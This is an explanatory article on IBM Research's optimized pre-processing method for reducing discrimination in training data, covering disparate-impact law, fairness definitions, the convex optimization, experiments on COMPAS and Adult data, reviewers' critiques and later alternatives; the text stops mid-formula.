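# IBM Research's optimized pre-processing for discrimination prevention

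## Discrimination in training data and the remedies available before 2017

Optimized pre-processing rewrites a dataset so that models trained on it discriminate less between groups such as men and women. Calmon, Wei and colleagues set out a first version in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* in April 2017, when all four authors worked at IBM. They presented the conference paper, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, that December. By then Flavio Calmon had moved to Harvard and Bhanukiran Vinzamuri had joined as a fifth author. The method makes small random changes to people's records, using probabilities that a convex optimization program computes. Most notably, the user decides in advance how far outcome rates may differ between groups and how much any one person's record may change. Some of the same researchers later helped build AI Fairness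 360, the open-source toolkit through which many programmers learned of the method.

### How a model inherits discrimination

In supervised learning, a programmer fits a model to past cases with known outcomes. A bank might have records of past loan applicants, with features (income, postal code) and an outcome (approved or refused). The fitting procedure selects the rule that best reproduces the outcomes from the features. If loan officers used to refuse creditworthy applicants because of their race, those refusals count as correct answers, and a model that repeats them scores better.

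Calmon and colleagues argue that deleting race from the training data is an insufficient remedy, because other features correlate with race and a model can discriminate through them. Their example is redlining, in which US lenders historically denied mortgages in postal codes where most residents were minorities.

Suppose a lender with a history of redlining approved 60% of applicants from the north of a town and 20% from the south, regardless of race. If 80% of white applicants live in the north and 80% of black applicants live in the south, the lender approved 52% of white applicants and 28% of black applicants. A model trained on these decisions, with race deleted and district as the only input, estimates a 60% chance of approval for northerners and 20% for southerners. If the lender then approves everyone whose estimate is above 50%, as a yes-or-no classifier usually does, every northerner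 gets a loan and no southerner does. The approval rates become 80% for white applicants and 20% for black applicants, which widens the gap from 24 percentage points to 60.

Calmon and colleagues point out that deleting race may also conceal the problem, because nobody can calculate the two approval rates without it. Deleting the district as well would help in this toy case, but in real data many features correlate with race to some degree, and most of them also contain information the lender has a legitimate use for.

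### Disparate impact and the 80% rule

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a decision-maker uses a protected attribute such as race or gender, from disparate impact, where outcomes differ markedly between groups although nobody used the attribute. Disparate impact does not require intent. The Supreme Court recognized it in employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disadvantaged black applicants and employees.

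The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes the present procedure in a disparate-impact case. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

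In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted a rule of thumb for spotting disparities that merit their attention. Under this "80% rule", or four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. If a firm hires 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The firm would have to hire at least 40% of the women to pass.

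The calculation does not account for how many people applied. Three hires out of ten women against five out of ten men also gives 0.6, though with so few applicants the difference could easily be chance. Pandya (2026) notes in *In Search of A Simple Test for Job Discrimination* that many critics think the rule's simplicity makes it less accurate than more complex statistical tests. The result also depends on which applicants are pooled. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used one vendor's screening algorithms. When they analyzed each position separately, they found that about 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. This pattern disappeared when they pooled all of the vendor's data.

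Calmon and colleagues thought one could translate a clear legal definition of this kind directly into a mathematical constraint, and they based their measure of discrimination on the ratio between two groups' rates.

The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The opinion was meant to help carry out Executive Order 14281, President Trump's 2025 order against disparate-impact liability. It lacks the force of law, and employers can still face liability, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission of its part of the 1978 guidelines in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but no final rule existed when the National Law Review reported the projection.

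The opinion's reasoning may matter more for the IBM method than what happens to the rule. Lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel hold that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. That could well include rewriting a dataset to bring hiring rates for two races closer together.

### Group fairness and individual fairness

Computer scientists have turned these legal ideas into conditions that one can check. A model satisfies group fairness when groups defined by a protected attribute receive similar outcomes. The form used most in this literature is statistical parity, under which the rates are equal:

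P(hired | woman) = P(hired | man)

Parity constrains only the overall selection rate for each group. An employer could meet it by choosing the best-qualified men and picking the same proportion of women at random, and the women's weaker results might later seem to justify hiring fewer of them. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues raised this sort of objection in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) and proposed individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment whatever their group. Their formal version uses a measure of how different any two people are for the task at hand, and two people's chances of each outcome may differ by no more than that amount. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart on this measure, their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.1.

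Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar two applicants are, and choosing one is hard. Individual fairness can also conflict with parity between groups. If past disadvantage has left one group with lower incomes, a bank may have to treat two people with the same income differently to approve both groups at equal rates.

Researchers have also studied conditions for predictive models, such as equal error rates across groups and calibration, which means that a predicted risk of 30% corresponds to a 30% frequency in every group. Work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and by Alexandra Chouldechova had recently shown that these two conditions conflict in most realistic cases. Calmon and colleagues considered both less relevant to their problem because they were changing data, not building a model. They aimed mainly for group fairness and addressed individual fairness by limiting how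 much each record could change.

### Three points of intervention

Anyone who wants a less biased model can change the training data (pre-processing), the learning algorithm (in-processing) or the finished model's decisions (post-processing). A typical in-processing method adds a penalty for discrimination to the quantity the algorithm minimizes. A typical post-processing method, such as the one Moritz Hardt and colleagues published in 2016, does not change the model but sets different cut-off scores for different groups.

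Calmon and colleagues chose pre-processing for its flexibility. It works with any learning algorithm because it changes only the dataset the algorithm receives. It also suits data publishing, because an agency could release a corrected dataset to outsiders whose models it will never see. In-processing cannot be used this way because it requires control over training. However, whoever corrects the data cannot control what a later model does with it, so any guarantee about the model's decisions depends on assumptions about how well the model fits.

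### Earlier pre-processing methods

*Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination* (2012), by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, described a method called reweighing, which leaves people's records unchanged. It gives each combination of group and outcome a weight equal to the number of people expected if group and outcome were independent, divided by the actual number. If 100 women and 100 men apply to the firm above, the overall hiring rate is 40%, and the weights are as follows:

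| Group and outcome | Actual number | Expected if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hired | 30 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Women, rejected | 70 | 60 | 0.86 |
| Men, hired | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Men, rejected | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |

A learning algorithm that takes the weights into account then trains on data in which both groups have a hiring rate of 40%.

In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), Michael Feldman and colleagues introduced the disparate impact remover, which changes the features and leaves the outcomes as they are. It adjusts each numerical feature until its distribution is the same in every group, while preserving people's rank within their group. A woman whose test score is at the 90th percentile among women ends up with the same score as a man at the 90th percentile among men. The user can also choose a partial repair, which moves the scores only part of the way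 toward the shared distribution.

Learning fair representations (LFR), by Richard Zemel and colleagues (2013), replaces the features altogether. It describes each person by their probabilities of belonging to a small number of prototypes, which are artificial typical cases learned in training. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three penalties: one for differences between the two groups' average probabilities of belonging to each prototype, one for losing information about the original features, and one for predicting outcomes badly.

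In other approaches, Sara Hajian and Josep Domingo-Ferrer altered individual records to remove discriminatory rules that could be mined from them, and Salvatore Ruggieri borrowed t-closeness, a condition from data privacy research.

Calmon and colleagues saw two main gaps in this work. It had no general optimization framework for balancing discrimination control against the usefulness of the data, and it set no explicit limit on changes to individuals' records. They added that the earlier methods lacked a probabilistic description, which would have connected them to statistical learning and information theory.

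The criticism fits some of these methods better than others. Reweighing cannot be set to accept a little discrimination in return for more accuracy, because its formula fixes the weights. But it leaves individual records unchanged, so it can hardly be faulted for distorting them. Feldman and colleagues did offer a trade-off, through partial repair. The IBM team's list of existing pre-processing methods does not include their remover, and the conference paper cites their work only for the notion of group fairness.

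Calmon and colleagues acknowledge that LFR is the closest predecessor, since it also combines group fairness, individual fairness and usefulness, but they object that it handles all three indirectly. The group penalty applies to the intermediate representation, not to the outcomes people receive. The information penalty compares old features with new ones but leaves out changes to the outcome, and usefulness depends on one particular classifier. In practice, LFR users choose the penalty weights and find out afterwards how much discrimination remains, whereas a constraint lets them set the permitted amount first.

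### The COMPAS and Adult datasets

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of re-offending. The news organization ProPublica published records of people COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, and these records are one of two public datasets that recur in tests of the IBM method. Calmon and colleagues used 7,214 of the records. The protected attribute is race, the features are charge severity, number of prior crimes and age category, and the outcome is whether the person re-offended. The COMPAS score is not among the variables. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as re-offending, so differences in how heavily police watch different neighborhoods can affect the recorded outcome.

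The Adult dataset, from a repository at the University of California, Irvine, holds records from the 1994 US census. Calmon and colleagues used 32,561 of them, with gender as the protected attribute. The features are age (rounded to decades) and years of education, and the outcome is whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Both outcomes, an arrest and an income, are facts about people's lives that someone might later use to train a model for making decisions, whereas the loan approvals in the example above are themselves decisions. Correcting a biased loan refusal in the training data is easy to justify, but it is harder to say what is being corrected when the record of an arrest that took place is changed.

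## The 2017 method: rewriting data by convex optimization

Optimized pre-processing uses a solver to search for the rewriting that changes the dataset as a whole the least, within the user's limits on discrimination and on changes to individual records.

Calmon and colleagues treat a dataset as a table of frequencies. Every variable must take a limited number of values, so the user first sorts numbers such as age into bands. In the preprint's COMPAS experiment, the protected attribute D combines race and gender into four groups. The features X have 18 combinations, from three age bands, two degrees of charge and three bands for prior crimes. The yes-or-no outcome Y doubles these to 36, so there are 4 × 36 = 144 possible kinds of record.

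The solver's output is a randomized mapping with a row for each of the 144 kinds of original record and a column for each of the 36 combinations that a record can turn into. For example, the record of a young man of a given race with a felony charge, no prior crimes and a new arrest might stay the same with probability 0.7, lose the new arrest with probability 0.2 and move up an age band with probability 0.1. The software draws each person's new record at random from the appropriate row and leaves D unchanged.

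### The optimization problem

With hats marking the rewritten versions, the problem is as follows:

Minimize Δ( p(X̂, Ŷ), p(X, Y) )

subject to J( p(Ŷ = y | D = d), p_T(y) ) ≤ ε for every group d and both outcomes y,

and E[ δ((x, y), (X̂, Ŷ)) | D = d, X = x, Y = y ] ≤ c for every kind of record (d, x, y).

The optimization keeps the rewritten data as close as possible to the original overall, while holding every group's outcome rate within a tolerance ε of a target p_T and the expected change to every kind of record below c. Both ε and c can vary between groups or records.

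The measure of discrimination is a ratio:

J(p, q) = | p/q − 1 |

For the firm that hired 30% of women and 50% of men, J(0.30, 0.50) is 0.4 and J(0.50, 0.30) is 0.67. Instead of using a target, the user can require J to stay below ε for every pair of groups, in both orders. An ε of 0.25 implies the 80% rule, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. This constraint is stricter than the rule because it also limits the ratio of rejection rates.

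The pairwise version needs more constraints, but it doesn't require choosing a target. Calmon and colleagues concede that the obvious target, the overall rate in the original data, could perpetuate existing bias. They consider how to choose a fairer one largely an open question.

A ratio also makes small gaps look large when rates are low. If 1% of one group and 2% of another receive a loan, the gap is one percentage point but J is 1. One reviewer of the conference paper by Calmon and colleagues thought the measure was poorly motivated for this reason, and the published version includes a warning that the measure may be too restrictive in such cases.

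With several protected attributes, such as race and gender, the user can control discrimination for each combination of them or for each attribute separately. Calmon and colleagues chose combinations because that is more stringent, though legal definitions usually cover one attribute at a time. The user can also apply the limit within segments, for example among applicants to the same university department. This matters because women could have a lower overall admission rate if more of them applied to competitive departments, even if each department admitted women and men at equal rates.

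### Measuring utility loss

Utility loss, Δ, is a statistical distance between the original and the rewritten data. The preprint's COMPAS experiment uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the conference paper uses total variation:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ | p(x, y) − q(x, y) |

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x, y) · log( p(x, y) / q(x, y) )

Total variation is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the original distribution. The divergence is zero when the distributions match and infinite if some kind of record in the original data disappears from the rewritten data. If an outcome splits 50/50 in the original data and 40/60 in the rewritten data, the total variation is 0.1 and the KL divergence, in natural logarithms, is about 0.02.

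Both distances compare the whole population before and after, averaged over D. Changes in opposite directions in two groups can therefore cancel out.

### Why distortion control is indispensable

If the user drops the limit on distortion and sets the target to the overall outcome rate, the solver could replace every record with a random draw from the whole population. The rewritten data would have the same distribution as the original, and every group would have the same outcome rate, so utility loss and measured discrimination would both be zero. But a 50-year-old defendant with no prior crimes might receive the record of a 22-year-old with four. Calmon and colleagues give this example and call the solution clearly objectionable, particularly for people to whom a model is later applied.

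One reviewer of the paper by Calmon and colleagues asked whether anyone could prove that a small KL divergence preserves a classifier's usefulness. The example shows that a small divergence isn't enough by itself. After the random redraw the divergence is exactly zero, but a model that receives randomly drawn features can't predict anything about the actual person. The distortion limit keeps the rewritten features informative, so the divergence alone doesn't fully measure the loss of usefulness, even though it is called "utility loss".

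In *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter*, Farokhi (2021) proved the kind of guarantee the reviewer wanted, but for a related method that rewrites only the features. For any fixed model, accuracy changes by at most twice the average total variation distance between the original and rewritten data. Farokhi measures that distance within each group and pairs the rewritten features with people's real outcomes, so redrawing the features at random would produce a large distance. The result doesn't carry over directly to the IBM method, which also rewrites outcomes and trains a new model on them.

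### Convexity

The unknowns in the problem are the entries of the mapping, 144 × 36 = 5,184 of them in the COMPAS example. The frequencies in the original data are fixed numbers, so each rewritten frequency is a weighted sum of unknowns:

p(x̂, ŷ) = Σ p(d, x, y) · p(x̂, ŷ | d, x, y)

where the sum runs over all original records (d, x, y). The groups' outcome rates and the expected distortions are weighted sums as well. Multiplying out the ratio constraint gives linear inequalities such as p(ŷ | d₁) ≤ (1 + ε) · p(ŷ | d₂). Total variation and KL divergence are convex functions of the rewritten frequencies, so the whole problem is convex.

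In a convex problem, a solution that no small adjustment can improve is the best one overall. A standard solver can therefore find the optimum from any starting point, or establish that no mapping meets the limits when none does. This matters in practice because if the rewritten data are disappointing, the user knows that the limits are responsible, not a search that stopped too early. One reviewer called the convexity obvious, and the proof is short.

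The size of the optimization problem is a more serious difficulty. Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2019) point out in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias* that the number of optimization variables grows with the number of possible records, which increases exponentially with the number of attributes. Their larger version of the COMPAS dataset has about 10¹¹ possible records.

### Applying the mapping to new people

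A model trained on rewritten data expects rewritten inputs, so a new applicant's features must go through the mapping too. The applicant's outcome is still unknown, whereas the mapping has separate rows for each outcome. Calmon and colleagues solve this by averaging the rows:

p(x̂ | d, x) = Σ p(x̂, ŷ | d, x, y) · p(y | d, x)

where the sum runs over y and ŷ. If 60% of past defendants with the same race, gender and features were rearrested, the row for rearrested people gets a weight of 0.6 and the row for the others gets 0.4. The limit on expected distortion still holds if c is the same for both outcomes. Otherwise the new limit is the corresponding weighted average.

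This step requires D, both to select the rows and to estimate the 60%. IBM's *Source code for aif360.algorithms.preprocessing.optim_preproc* (2018) also requires D. Its function for transforming unlabeled data stops with an error if the protected attributes differ from those in the training data. An organization that cannot lawfully consult race when making a decision therefore cannot use the mapping as designed, even if the model never receives race as an input.

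The method also draws new people's rewritten records at random, so two applicants of the same race with identical features can receive different records. The model may then approve one and refuse the other.

### When the guarantee reaches the model's decisions

The constraint limits discrimination in the rewritten outcomes Ŷ, but applicants face the model's output, Ỹ. If the model can use D and reproduces the rewritten data well, so that p(ỹ | x̂, d) ≈ p(ŷ | x̂, d), then averaging over the features gives p(ỹ | d) ≈ p(ŷ | d), and the limit approximately applies to Ỹ too.

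That condition is demanding. Suppose both groups have a 40% approval rate in the rewritten data, but everyone in the first group has a 40% chance of approval, while half of the second group have an 80% chance and the rest have none. Even if a model learns these probabilities perfectly, a lender that approves everyone above 50% will approve nobody from the first group and half of the second. The approximation argument doesn't cover this cut-off because it applies only to models whose outputs follow the learned probabilities.

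Withholding D from the model causes a different failure. Take the town from the redlining example, with equal numbers of white and black applicants, and suppose the rewritten approval rates are these:

| | North | South | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants (80% live in the north) | 45% | 20% | 40% |
| Black applicants (20% live in the north) | 80% | 30% | 40% |

The data satisfy parity exactly, but a model that sees only the district learns each district's average rate, 52% in the north and 28% in the south. Its average estimate is then about 47% for white applicants and 33% for black applicants, so much of the gap returns.

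The guarantee still holds without D if the rewritten outcome depends on D only through the rewritten features. Adding this requirement makes the problem non-convex, and Calmon and colleagues suggest two ways to handle this. The first is to keep the original relationship between features and outcome and rewrite only the features. A classifier trained on the original data then remains usable, but there may be no mapping that meets the limits. The second is to alternate between optimizing the features and optimizing the outcomes, which may stop at a suboptimal solution.

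The preprint also shows that if discrimination control holds at ε, seeing a person's rewritten outcome increases the best possible accuracy of guessing their group by a factor of at most 1 + ε. With two groups of equal size and an ε of 0.1, nobody could guess right more than 55% of the time. If an auditor can guess group membership from the outcomes more accurately than this, the data violate the limit.

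### How much data the guarantee needs

So far the argument assumes that the user knows the true frequencies. In practice they come from a sample of n people, and the mapping may perform worse on the population the sample came from. Calmon and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − β, the limit on discrimination rises from ε by an amount of the order of

√( (m/n) · log(1 + n/m) + (1/n) · log(1/β) )

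where m is the number of possible records. The same term applies to utility loss. Distortion control needs no such correction, because it restricts each row of the mapping regardless of how common the record is. The proof also assumes that no combination of group and outcome is too rare.

The preprint stated the bound without m, giving the error only as on the order of √((1/n) · log(n/β)). A reviewer objected that this hid the most important term. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles m, so the number of people needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and the reviewer concluded that the framework was not learnable in this sense. The reviewer raised the paper's score after discussion with the authors. The published version includes m in the bound and advises users with many features to use fewer features or merge categories.

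The objection matters even for small problems. In the preprint's COMPAS experiment, m is 144 and n is about 5,000. If the unspecified constant is 1 and β is 0.05, the added term is 0.32, more than three times the ε of 0.1 that the experiment was meant to enforce. Reducing the term to 0.05 would require about 465,000 records. Actual errors may be far smaller than this worst-case bound, but the bound gives little assurance for a dataset of this size.

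### The COMPAS example

For their main COMPAS example in the preprint, Calmon and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and c to 0.5 and used the pairwise form of discrimination control. Moving up or down one band in age or prior crimes costs 1, and a change in the degree of the charge costs 2. Deleting a recorded reoffense costs 2 and adding one costs 10,000, as does a jump of more than one band. They chose these penalties by judgment, for demonstration. The share of people with a recorded reoffense changed as follows:

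| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 0.593 | 0.404 |
| Caucasian men | 0.430 | 0.404 |
| African-American women | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| Caucasian women | 0.367 | 0.367 |

Before the rewriting, the rate for African-American men was 62% higher than the rate for Caucasian women. Afterwards it was 10% higher, the maximum ε allows. Because adding reoffenses carries such a heavy penalty, the solver could hardly raise the lowest rate, so it lowered the higher ones to the limit. The rate for African-American women was already within it. The KL divergence was 0.021, about the same as for the change from 50/50 to 40/60 above.

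Among African-American men under 25 with a recorded reoffense, the most common change was to delete the reoffense, followed by moving the man to the 25–45 age band. Similar changes were less likely for Caucasian men of the same age. As a side effect of feature changes, the recorded reoffending rate rose among Caucasian men aged 25–45 with one to three prior crimes, although the penalties made adding a reoffense to anyone's record very unlikely.

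The fall from 0.593 to 0.404 means the mapping deleted the recorded reoffense of about 32% of the African-American men who had one. That is hard to reconcile with the stated settings. If the penalty for a deletion is 2 and the expected penalty may not exceed 0.5, the mapping can delete at most 25% of these reoffenses. The limit would be 12.5% if the penalty is squared, as the preprint's formula for total distortion suggests. That formula includes only the features, so it is unclear how the calculation included the penalty for changing an outcome.

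### Does the method provide individual fairness?

Calmon and colleagues say that distortion control ensures "a degree of individual fairness". Distortion control limits how far each record may move from its original state, whereas individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues define it, compares the chances of two similar people. The random redraw satisfies Dwork's condition perfectly because it gives everybody the same chances, yet distortion control exists to prevent it.

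A mapping can also stay within the distortion limit and still treat similar people differently. In the COMPAS example, the mapping deleted about 32% of recorded reoffenses for African-American men but only 6% for Caucasian men. Part of that gap could reflect differences in the men's other features, but the mapping has separate rows for each race, and nothing requires two men who differ only in race to have the same chance of a reoffense being deleted.

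Calmon and colleagues compare their approach to the "fair affirmative action" that Dwork and colleagues proposed for cases where parity and individual fairness conflict. Dwork's version requires individual fairness within each group but not between groups. The IBM method does not require it within groups either.

The phrase "a degree" has some basis, though. If the distortion measure is an ordinary distance, two people who start r apart end up at most r + 2c apart on average. With c at 0.5, two identical people could end up a full step apart. Even this loose bound does not apply to the COMPAS penalties, which are not an ordinary distance because adding a reoffense is penalized 5,000 times as heavily as deleting one.

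Another weakness is that distortion control limits only the average distortion. One reviewer of Calmon and colleagues' paper worried that a very suitable loan applicant could, with a low probability, have their features changed drastically. With c at 0.5, a change with a distortion of 100 can happen to one person in 200. The user can rule out extreme changes by assigning them infinite distortion, but only those they think to list. The Adult experiment did this, so the mapping could never change someone's age by more than a decade, lower their education, or raise it by more than a year. Smaller changes had a probability of at most 5% or 10%, depending on the type.

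Boswell and Prakash (2020), in *On the Fairness of 'Fake' Data in Legal AI*, object to rewriting data at all. If a court's model learns from altered cases, a defendant's result may depend on prior convictions that never existed, which they argue violates the individual fairness the method is meant to provide. They also worry that the 2017 paper gives no guidance on choosing c, so a programmer could set it without any legal oversight. Their argument concerns the training data, but it seems even stronger for new people, because the method alters the defendant's own record before the model assesses it.

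### Setting the limits, and when they conflict

Most of the method's ethical judgments lie in the distortion measure, which users must design for each dataset. One reviewer asked Calmon and colleagues how sensitive the results were to this choice. Another saw the measure's flexibility as both a strength and a limitation, since experts can adapt it to their field but the meaning of fairness may change dramatically with the settings, and asked for guidelines or defaults. The published paper recommends neither and leaves the values to the practitioner. Dwork and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their similarity measure, but they wanted it to be public and open to debate, and expected a regulator or civil rights organization to typically supply it.

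The same two reviewers noted that the limits on discrimination and distortion can conflict, leaving no mapping that satisfies both. In the preprint's COMPAS data, with c at 0.25, Calmon and colleagues could find no solution when ε was about 0.2 or lower. At about 0.6 and above, the original data already met the limit and needed no change. The published paper mentions this possible conflict in one sentence. Calmon and colleagues' summary for a 2018 tutorial describes software that checks whether a solution exists before proceeding.

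Setting the penalty for deleting a reoffense to 1 instead of 2 reproduces the figure of 0.2. With c at 0.25, the mapping can then delete a quarter of recorded reoffenses, which lowers the rate for African-American men from 0.593 to 0.445, still 21% above the rate for Caucasian women. A penalty of 1 would also permit the 32% deletion rate in the main example, so the printed penalty may be wrong.

One reviewer asked whether the lack of a solution reveals something about the dataset. In this case it shows that, under those penalties, no mapping can bring the groups within 20% of each other unless the user accepts more rewriting. *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) analyzes a related convex problem more generally. In that problem, the lowest achievable discrimination is a convex function of the permitted distortion, so each further relaxation of the distortion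 limit reduces discrimination by less than the one before.

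## Tests of the method and the work that followed, 2017 to 2026

Calmon and colleagues tested optimized pre-processing by training models on rewritten data and measuring how much those models discriminated. Discrimination fell roughly as intended, but the models became less accurate, and the calculation is practical only for datasets with a few features. Much of the later work, including a successor method by three of the five inventors, is aimed at removing that limit.

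### The classifier experiments

The experiments used the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute, and the Adult data, with gender. Each dataset had only two groups because LFR, the main comparison, works with no more than two.

Calmon and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts and used each part in turn for testing (five-fold cross-validation). They computed the mapping from the other four parts, with ε at 0.05 or 0.1, and used it to rewrite those records. They then fitted two standard models: a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They also rewrote the test records, using the version of the mapping for people whose outcome is unknown.

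They measured discrimination by applying the ratio J to the two groups' average predictions. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Models trained on the original COMPAS data discriminated substantially. Dropping race hardly affected AUC but left much of the discrimination in place. Learning fair representations (LFR) reduced discrimination further and still predicted well. Optimized pre-processing brought discrimination close to the chosen limit, ε, but lowered AUC more than LFR did.

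On the Adult dataset, dropping gender reduced discrimination considerably. Optimized pre-processing reduced it further, toward the targets, but again lowered AUC. LFR reduced discrimination only slightly.

Calmon and colleagues suggest that LFR kept more accuracy on COMPAS because it can use any representation of the data, whereas their method must keep the original variables and stay within the distortion limit. A looser limit could recover some of the lost accuracy.

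The AUC figures measure predictions against people's original outcomes, which the method deliberately alters. A lower AUC would matter little if those outcomes were biased decisions, but the outcomes in these tests are arrests and incomes.

The discrimination figures are also limited because they compare average predictions, which were presumably probabilities, since AUC requires outputs that rank people. The figures therefore provide little evidence about a lender who approves everyone with a predicted probability above 50%, a case the method's guarantee does not cover.

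### The disputed comparison with LFR

No code for LFR was available, so Calmon and colleagues wrote their own version. They used the penalty weights that LFR's inventors had recommended: 50 for group fairness, 0.01 for individual fairness and 1 for accuracy.

One reviewer of the paper by Calmon and colleagues called the comparison unfair because nobody had tuned these weights. Another thought it was probably fair but uninformative, because neither method had been tuned, so readers could not tell how well either might perform. A third pointed out that LFR beat the new method on both measures on COMPAS. This reviewer also doubted that the method was practical, because the loss of AUC was much bigger than the difference between a simple model and a random forest.

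In the published paper, Calmon and colleagues write, "we do not claim that our method outperforms LFR", because adjusting the parameters of either method gives different trade-offs. On the Adult dataset, LFR reached low discrimination with other weights, but with a large loss of AUC.

LFR's weak result on Adult also depends on the measure. The original LFR experiments used the difference between the groups' rates, whereas J is a ratio, which makes gaps look larger when rates are low. Optimized pre-processing constrains this ratio directly, so J was bound to favor the IBM method. The IBM team also prepared the data with 31 yes-or-no features, while the original LFR experiments used 103.

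The experiments support the claim that users can set the level of discrimination in advance, which is harder with LFR. But they covered only two values of ε, and one reviewer wanted a finer range before accepting that the method controls the trade-off. They also did not include any in-processing or post-processing method.

### Why the method handles only a few features

Calmon and colleagues report that all their experiments ran in minutes on a standard laptop. That was possible because they used so few features.

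The mapping in the preprint's COMPAS example has 5,184 unknowns. Adding a feature with ten possible values multiplies the number of rows and the number of columns each by ten, which gives 518,400 unknowns. A second such feature gives about 52 million.

The larger COMPAS dataset that Celis and colleagues used describes only a few thousand people, but a full mapping for it would have around 10²² entries with two protected groups.

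Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon, three of the method's inventors, report in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification* (2019) that the original method does not scale beyond about five features.

### A maximum-entropy alternative

Several later methods also optimize data under fairness constraints, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). Celis and colleagues' method also searches for a fairer distribution close to the original data, but describes that distribution with far fewer numbers.

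They represent each record α as a string of d yes-or-no attributes. The user supplies a starting distribution q and a target average for each attribute, such as 50% women. The method then finds the distribution p that meets the targets and is closest to q in KL divergence. This is the maximum-entropy principle, and the solution always has the form

p(α) = q(α) · exp(λ₁α₁ + … + λ_dα_d) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The only unknowns are the λs, one per attribute. With 20 attributes there are 20 unknowns, although there are about a million possible records.

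Computing Z still means adding up a term for every possible record, which could make the calculation as slow as before. Celis and colleagues avoid this through their choice of q. In their experiments, q spreads half of its probability evenly over all possible records and assigns the other half according to a reweighted version of the original data. For the even half, the sum simplifies to a short product, (1 + e^λ₁) × … × (1 + e^λ_d), divided by the number of possible records. For the reweighted half, the sum includes only records that occur in the data.

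Both halves of q have equal outcome rates across groups. Moving from q to p can make these rates unequal, so Celis and colleagues prove a lower limit on the ratio between them. The limit was 0.85 for a small version of COMPAS with gender as the protected attribute, but only 0.23 for Adult. The measured ratios were at least 0.97 in both cases.

To compare methods, they trained decision trees on 10,000 records drawn from each corrected dataset. The first number in each cell below is the ratio between the two groups' rates of a given prediction, where 1 is parity, and the second is accuracy:

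| Dataset and protected attribute | Original data | Optimized pre-processing | Reweighing | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.36 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.78 | 0.95 / 0.77 |
| Small COMPAS, gender | 0.72 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.66 | 0.95 / 0.64 |
| Small COMPAS, race | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.58 | 0.96 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.65 |
| Large COMPAS, gender | 0.73 / 0.65 | infeasible | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.88 / 0.63 |
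| Large COMPAS, race | 0.72 / 0.66 | infeasible | 0.85 / 0.41 | 0.91 / 0.64 |

These ratios concern yes-or-no predictions, so they partly fill the gap left by the 2017 experiments. Optimized pre-processing did well when gender was the protected attribute. With race, it was the least accurate method on the small COMPAS dataset, and its ratio varied widely between test runs.

Reweighing, the simple formula from 2012, performed about as well as optimized pre-processing or better on the small COMPAS data, but worse on Adult. It took less than 0.2 seconds on both datasets. Optimized pre-processing took 62 seconds on Adult and 25 seconds on small COMPAS, while maximum entropy took 10 and 2.5 seconds. Maximum entropy took about 40 seconds on the large COMPAS data.

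Optimized pre-processing stayed closer to the original data than maximum entropy did. On the small COMPAS dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, its KL divergence was 0.02, compared with 0.35 for maximum entropy. Maximum entropy also generates artificial records that don't correspond to particular people, so it cannot limit how much any one person's record changes. But Celis and colleagues point out that maximum entropy suits settings where the decision-maker does not know people's group or may not legally use it.

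### FairScoreTransformer: editing scores

Wei and colleagues took a different route and stopped editing features. Their FairScoreTransformer edits only the score r(x), which is the predicted probability of a positive outcome for someone with features x. A score of 0.7 might mean a 70% chance of repaying a loan. The method looks for new scores r′(x) that solve this problem:

Minimize E[ −r(X) · log r′(X) − (1 − r(X)) · log(1 − r′(X)) ]

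subject to −ε ≤ E[r′(X) | D = d] − E[r′(X)] ≤ ε for every group d.

The objective is to minimize cross-entropy, which is smallest when the scores are unchanged. The constraint keeps each group's average score within ε of the overall average. A variant compares only people with the same actual outcome, such as those who repaid. This is a form of equalized odds, a fairness condition that the 2017 method does not address.

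The solution is a formula:

r′ = ( 1 + μ − √( (1 + μ)² − 4rμ ) ) / (2μ)

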